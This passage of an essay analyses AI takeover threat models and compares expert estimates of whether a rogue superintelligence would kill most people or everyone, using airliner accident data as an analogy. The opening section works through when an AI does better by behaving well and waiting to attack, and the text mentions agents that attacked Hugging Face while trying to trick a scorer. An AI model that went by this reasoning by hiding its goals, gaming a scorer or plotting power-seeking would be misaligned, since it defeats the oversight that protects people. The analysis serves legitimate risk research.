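More seriously, an AI could wait to attack until the defence is weaker. Carlsmith thinks a system with long-term goals might behave well long after its release, because seizing power openly would not yet be worth the risk. Meanwhile, companies and governments might give it more to do. If it came to run the monitoring systems, the power grid and the weapons, people might have little left to resist with. This could happen first at an AI company, since its own models would help to build and check their successors.

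The inequality for an AI that depends on human workers, *w* × *p* > *s*, applies here too. The AI's best chance of success is the larger of *s* (attacking now) and *w* × *p* (getting through the wait and then succeeding). Suppose that *s* is 20%, *w* is 50% and *p* is 60%. The AI does better by waiting, which gives it a 30% chance. If people build defences that cut *s* to 5% but don't change *w* or *p*, its chance is still 30%. If they also get better at finding hidden misbehaviour, so that *w* falls to 20%, its chance drops to 12%.

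Stronger locks and faster emergency services therefore protect people mainly from an AI that is impatient or expects its developers to replace it soon. The people who test and monitor a patient AI would have to catch it during the years when it appears to behave well. Waiting is risky for the AI too, because researchers may learn to read its goals directly. Many systems will also not have goals that reach that far ahead. The agents of 2026 showed little of this patience. They left tens of thousands of messages on a message board where investigators could read them.

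Whether AI helps defence more than attack therefore depends largely on whether companies use it to look for hidden motives before they hand over control. Cotra draws a similar conclusion from the July attack. She wants companies, researchers and governments to develop a science of training models that are not motivated to cheat. She also wants minimum standards for every developer, because a company that did this work alone could still lose the race to one that didn't.

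## Is the death of most people less likely than the death of everyone?

A failed attempt to stop an AI could leave people worse off than no attempt at all. John Clark Levin expects superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or practically everyone, partly because he thinks people will fight. If he is right, the partial outcome, in which most people die but some survive, is less likely than extinction. (The death of most people can't itself be less likely than the death of everyone, because it includes it.)

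### Levin's case for all or nothing

Levin's 2026 note argues that an AI is unlikely to take power without killing many people and then kill them as a by-product of its growing industry. The AI would have to take all power almost instantly, because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately. It would also have to care about human life just enough to choose a bloodless route to power, even though that route was probably harder, but not enough to mind killing billions afterwards.

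He thinks people would more likely resist, and either defeat the AI early or provoke it into exterminating them to remove the threat. He sees few stable situations in which an AI has killed billions of people but leaves the survivors alone because they are so little trouble.

This argument is good for people who can fight but weaker for people who can't, since an AI has a reason to kill soldiers and saboteurs that doesn't apply to fishermen on a distant island. An AI could also kill billions to win power and then spare the rest. That would require only a motive to spare people that was too slight to matter during the takeover, not a finely balanced preference.

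Levin also argues that defences tend to fail all at once. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep most patients alive until they are overwhelmed, and deaths can then rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and massacres may follow. He expects the same of the armed forces, power grids and supply chains that would protect people from a superintelligence.

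That explains why deaths might jump suddenly, but not why they would reach 100%. A tenfold rise from 2%, for example, would bring deaths to 20%. The people who depend least on hospitals and power grids would also lose the least when these failed.

His next argument is that few combinations of ability and intent would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity. For thousands of years nobody could quickly destroy a city centre, but within a few decades of Hiroshima people could do it tens of thousands of times over. An AI's power might grow in the same way, from too little to kill billions to enough to kill trillions, if there were that many people. If, for illustration, an AI could kill between a million and a quadrillion people, and each tenfold step in that range were equally likely, there would be a 3% chance that it could kill more than half of humanity but not everyone, and a 57% chance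 that it could kill everyone.

But an AI that can kill everyone need not do so. Similarly, states with nuclear weapons have not used one in war since 1945. The death of most people but not everyone also covers much more than the death of about half. It includes every outcome from just under 4.1 billion survivors down to one, such as cases where an AI keeps five million workers alive or overlooks an island.

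Finally, Levin doubts that a rogue superintelligence would calculate carefully. He thinks when today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI might similarly decide to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself, after a physics experiment upset its understanding of the world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 don't fit this description well, since they were mostly trying to learn how to trick a scorer. An irrational AI might also be worse at a task as demanding as finding the last survivors.

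### Do airliner accidents follow this pattern?

Levin compares AI catastrophes to airliner accidents. He writes that most accidents kill nobody, that roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and that only a small minority kill a share such as 35% or 50%. He calls the analogy loose, but its factual claims are easy to check against the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which cover every civil aviation accident in the country.

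The NTSB's *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001) covers 568 airline accidents between 1983 and 2000. Of the 71 fatal accidents, 34 killed at least 80% of the people on board, 31 killed fewer than 20%, and only 6 fell in between. At least two of the 71 killed only people outside the aircraft, but this hardly changes the pattern. So Levin is right that intermediate death tolls are rare.

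These figures include cargo flights with very few people on board. A better test is a set of 35 serious accidents between 1983 and 2017, which involved an average of 109 people each. All included a fire, at least one death or serious injury, and heavy damage to the aircraft. The breakdown in the table comes from Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020).

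| Share of people on board who died | Accidents |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1–19% | 6 |
| 20–39% | 3 |
| 40–59% | 1 |
| 60–79% | 1 |
| 80–99% | 5 |
| Everyone | 9 |

Here, 9 of the 25 fatal accidents killed everyone, which is closer to a third than a half. The accident in the 40–59% row appears to be a 1992 crash at LaGuardia Airport in New York, which killed 27 of 51 people. So 16 accidents killed more than half of those on board, and 9 of these (56%) killed everyone. That percentage is the airliner equivalent of P(extinction | D > 0.5), and it is only just above the 50% it must exceed for Levin's view to hold.

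Two of the accidents that killed most but not all people had a single survivor, out of 71 people in Reno in 1985 and out of 155 in Romulus, Michigan, in 1987. Those accidents are easy to mistake for ones that killed everyone, as is a catastrophe that leaves a few thousand people alive on remote islands.

The NTSB data also suggest why the pattern occurs. In 7 of the 26 serious accidents up to 2000, investigators judged that the impact was too violent to survive, and only one of the 751 people on board lived. In the other 19, 77% survived. Deaths come close to all or nothing when a single force hits everyone at once and is far more than a human body can bear. Heat that made the planet unlivable would be such a force. Wars and diseases affect people less uniformly. For example, influenza killed about a fifth of the people in Western Samoa but nobody in neighboring American Samoa.

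### What Levin's numbers imply

Levin gives a 29% chance that humans either go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant that an AI keeps in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures are not conditional on a takeover.

He adds that, given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. He doesn't show the calculation, but one can reproduce it by treating every case with more than 1% deaths as a takeover and assuming that half of humanity dies on average in the middle range:

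(0.29 × 100% + 0.08 × 50%) / (0.29 + 0.08) = 89%.

This leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If they accounted for 10 of the 63 percentage points, the expected share of people who die in a takeover would fall to 70%.

If half of the 8% involves the death of most people, and *r* is the probability of a captive remnant, then extinction has a probability of 29% − *r* and the partial outcome has a probability of 4% + *r*. Extinction is more likely as long as *r* is below 12.5%. Levin doesn't say how much of his 29% is *r*, so we can't quite be sure from his published numbers that the partial outcome is less likely.

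His categories also have no obvious place for a small number of free survivors, the outcome that the argument from remote places makes more likely. If 99.9% of people died and 8.2 million lived on in remote places, the death toll would be above 99%, but humanity would be neither extinct nor captive. His three figures add up to 100%, so he must either include this case in the 29% or give it almost no probability.

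### Greenblatt's estimate and its parts

Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He gives a 25% chance that this causes extinction within 300 years, and expects about 50% of the people now alive to die. The second figure is an average over very different outcomes. It would also be 50% if there were equal chances that everybody died and that nobody did.

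| Cause of death | Many people die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The takeover itself | No probability given, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| A wish to kill people | 8% | 4% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

For industrial expansion, he starts with the 85% chance that the AI has a slight motive to spare people and the 20% chance that this motive would not be enough. He lowers the 20% to about 15% to allow for a 30% chance that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for them. This gives a 72% chance (0.85 × 0.85) that the AI has a sufficient motive, and so a 28% chance that expansion kills a large share of people. He reduces the 28% to 25% because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

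If the three causes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to extinction is

1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 22%,

which is close to his rounded 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects 35% of people to die, so the total is 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51%.

The chance that an AI has a motive to spare people matters most. Greenblatt thinks an AI with full power and no such motive would kill everyone, and his 15% estimate for extinction through industrial expansion equals the chance that the motive is missing. The next table uses this assumption and changes one input at a time.

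| Change | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The wish to kill everyone is twice as likely (8%) | 26% |
| The takeover itself is twice as likely to kill everyone (10%) | 27% |
| A missing motive is twice as likely (30%) | 36% |
| A missing motive has a probability of 85% | 86% |

The last row uses the top of the range given by the reader who thought an AI had only a 10% to 15% chance of caring even slightly. So Greenblatt and this reader could agree about everything else and still disagree about whether extinction is likely.

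Greenblatt gives no probability for the partial outcome, and his figures are compatible with either answer. He estimates that a takeover kills 25% of people on average, and extinction accounts for 5 of those percentage points. If every other takeover killed about a fifth of humanity, the partial outcome could come only from expansion or the wish to kill, and its probability would be about 12%, well below that of extinction. But if a quarter of takeovers killed 80% of people and the others that left survivors killed nobody, the average would be the same and the probability of the partial outcome would be about 29%. (Both calculations count "many people" as most people and treat the causes as independent.) Greenblatt leaves this open, writing that the takeover could kill a majority or almost no one.

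In a later comment under the Redwood Research notes, he became slightly more pessimistic. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of people to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If that 25% also refers to expansion, an expansion that killed most people would have about a 71% chance of killing practically everyone. This is the closest he comes to estimating P(extinction | D > 0.5), though he warns that the answer depends on what counts as extinction.

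### Would killing people help an AI take over?

Some of the best objections to Greenblatt's estimate concern the takeover, in which he expects only a quarter of people to die. One commenter argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to guard against missiles, sabotage and people building a rival AI, so killing nearly everyone as soon as it had enough robots would make the rest of its plan much simpler. The commenter added that an AI could safely leave people alone only if it had suddenly become far more powerful than everyone else, which Greenblatt considers one of the less likely ways for AI to develop.

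Greenblatt based his argument partly on human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's population. One objection is that coup leaders need people to rule, and an AI may not. Greenblatt replied that some countries get most of their income from minerals and need very few of their citizens, yet coups there don't usually involve mass killing. A commenter answered that even those leaders have to sell the minerals, and foreign governments might stop buying after a massacre. An AI that controlled the whole world wouldn't depend on foreign buyers.

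The objection seems right about motives, but Greenblatt answers it well on timing. In AI 2027, the AI gains power gradually. Killing people earlier would only have provoked a stronger response, and by the time the AI can kill everyone safely, it hardly needs to. Greenblatt also asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%. If not, an AI that kills for strategic reasons might stop well short of extinction.

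Another objection is that an AI with a slight motive to spare people might still choose something else every time, just as someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches. Greenblatt replies that he means an AI that would give up a fixed share of its resources for people. This requirement makes his 85% harder to accept, because the AI has to care about people in this particular way.

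### MacAskill, Christiano and a survey from 2008

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that if AI disempowered humanity, there would be a more than 50% chance, and perhaps 80% or more, that the human species would still exist after 2100. Supporting today's whole civilisation would take about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so he thinks humans would survive if even a few AIs had some small reason to keep them alive, such as curiosity, nostalgia or a promise to human allies.

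MacAskill's estimate is about whether the species survives, so it would be correct even if only a few thousand people lived. One commenter found a death toll of around 35% implausible and thought tolls below 5% and above 95% were both more likely, even in a violent takeover. MacAskill and this commenter could both be right, since 410 million people would still be alive if 95% of humanity died.

In 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave an 11% chance that a takeover would kill most people (more than half) within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a further 9% chance that most people would die in that period for other reasons, such as a more destructive war. According to Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, he had earlier told a podcast that there was a 10% to 20% chance of a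 takeover with many or most people dead.

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said they changed from day to day. He gave no separate probability that a takeover would kill everyone, so readers can't tell from his estimates whether he considers the death of most, but not all, people less likely than extinction.

The oldest of these estimates come from an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the participants' median probabilities for disasters before 2100.

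| Cause | At least 1 million die | At least 1 billion die | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

AI is the only cause in the table for which the median for a billion deaths equals the median for extinction. Equal medians don't mean that each participant gave the same answer to both questions, so they don't show that participants ruled out an AI killing a billion people but not everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend treating the results with caution. They left out missing answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected various biases to affect the rest. Still, the participants seem to have thought about AI much as Levin does.

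### Which estimates can be compared?

| Source and event | Probability | Condition | Time horizon | What counts as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin: extinction or a captive remnant | 29% | None stated beyond superintelligence | None stated | Everyone dead, or a tiny remnant in captivity |
| Levin: 1% to 99% of people die | 8% | The same | None stated | Not applicable |
| Greenblatt: extinction | 25% | Misaligned AI takeover | 300 years after the takeover | Every human dead, including through unwanted uploading |
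| Greenblatt: average share of people who die | 50% of people | Misaligned AI takeover | None stated | Not applicable |
| MacAskill: the species does not survive | Below 50%, perhaps 20% or less | AI disempowers humanity | Until 2100 | No human species |
| Christiano: a takeover kills most people | 11% | None | 10 years after AI makes human labour obsolete | Not applicable |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: AI kills at least a billion people | 5% | None | Before 2100 | Not applicable |
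| Sandberg and Bostrom: AI causes extinction | 5% | None | Before 2100 | Not defined |

Christiano gives a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of one in which most people die, which implies a 50% chance that most people die if AI takes over. He says his probability that most people die is close to the share of people he expects to die, so he and Greenblatt agree on roughly 50%. Their agreement provides less support than two independent estimates would, because both think survival depends mainly on an AI caring a little about people, and both could be wrong about that.

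Levin's 29% is not directly comparable to Greenblatt's 25%, which assumes a takeover. If Levin's takeovers are the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, his chance of extinction or a captive remnant given a takeover is 78%, about three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction. Multiplying Greenblatt's 25% by Christiano's 22% chance of a takeover gives an overall extinction risk of 5.5%. That is close to the 5% from 2008, but the deadlines differ and the agreement may be a coincidence.

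MacAskill's figure is harder to compare with Greenblatt's. MacAskill thinks people would feel fine about most of the ways AI might disempower them, whereas Greenblatt excludes power that AIs gain through fair trade with people. Including these milder cases should lower MacAskill's probability of extinction given disempowerment, even if the two agree about violent takeovers.

The questions in the 2008 survey and the 2022 tournament covered events by 2100 and did not assume a takeover. In the survey, the medians for extinction and mass death were equal, while in the tournament the median for extinction was 18% to 25% of the median for mass death. Differences between the participants may explain part of this gap. The thresholds for mass death were similar, at a billion people in the survey, or about 15% of humanity in 2008, and 10% of humanity in the tournament.

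A forecast of the worst outcome can depend as much on how that outcome is defined as on who makes the forecast. Greenblatt wrote that the 2023 project's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the catastrophic AI takeovers he expects. He thinks the economy would usually boom under AI control and that those in power would usually keep some people alive, so neither the economy nor the population would fall below the project's limits.

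### How many extinctions would have to leave survivors?

Let E be the probability of extinction and S the probability of the partial outcome. If a share *q* of the extinction cases turns out to leave survivors, extinction falls to E × (1 − *q*) and the partial outcome rises to S + E × *q*. The two are equally likely when

*q* = (E − S) / 2E.

*q* is 43% using Levin's figures without a captive remnant, which are 29% for extinction and 4% for the partial outcome. It is 23% using the first reading of Greenblatt's figures, which gives 22% and 12%. It can never be more than 50%, because moving half of extinction's probability to the partial outcome makes the partial outcome at least as likely as extinction.

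Whether remote places could provide that many survivors depends on why everyone else died. In Greenblatt's estimate, they would help mainly if the takeover itself was the cause. Industrial expansion could make even the remotest places uninhabitable, and an AI trying to kill everyone would search them. If people in remote places survived every takeover that would otherwise have killed everyone, the probability of extinction would fall from 22% to 18%, still slightly above that of the partial outcome, which would rise from 12% to 16%.

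Remote populations could make a larger difference in Levin's scenario, where most of the danger comes from an AI killing people who resist it. If the AI stopped once nobody could threaten it, people in remote places might often survive. They would be in much more danger if it wanted to make sure nobody could ever threaten it again.

Greenblatt's estimate already depends heavily on people being useful to an AI. He guesses that about 60% of his confidence that an AI would have a slight motive to keep people alive comes from possible trade with others who care about people, and 40% from the AI itself caring about them. He later put the chance that an AI cares enough by itself at 35%. On that figure, the motive would be missing in 65% of cases without trade, and the chance of extinction after a takeover would rise to about 68%.

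However, trading partners might not want what people want for themselves. One commenter pointed out that an AI wouldn't yet know who the buyers were or what they would pay for. It might store people as frozen bodies or digital copies, which it could offer to more kinds of buyer and revive later if somebody wanted them alive. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for people as death.

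Usefulness could also make the death of most people, but not all, more likely, since a buyer might be satisfied with a few thousand living people. Most people would then die in some of the cases where Greenblatt expects trade to protect nearly everyone.
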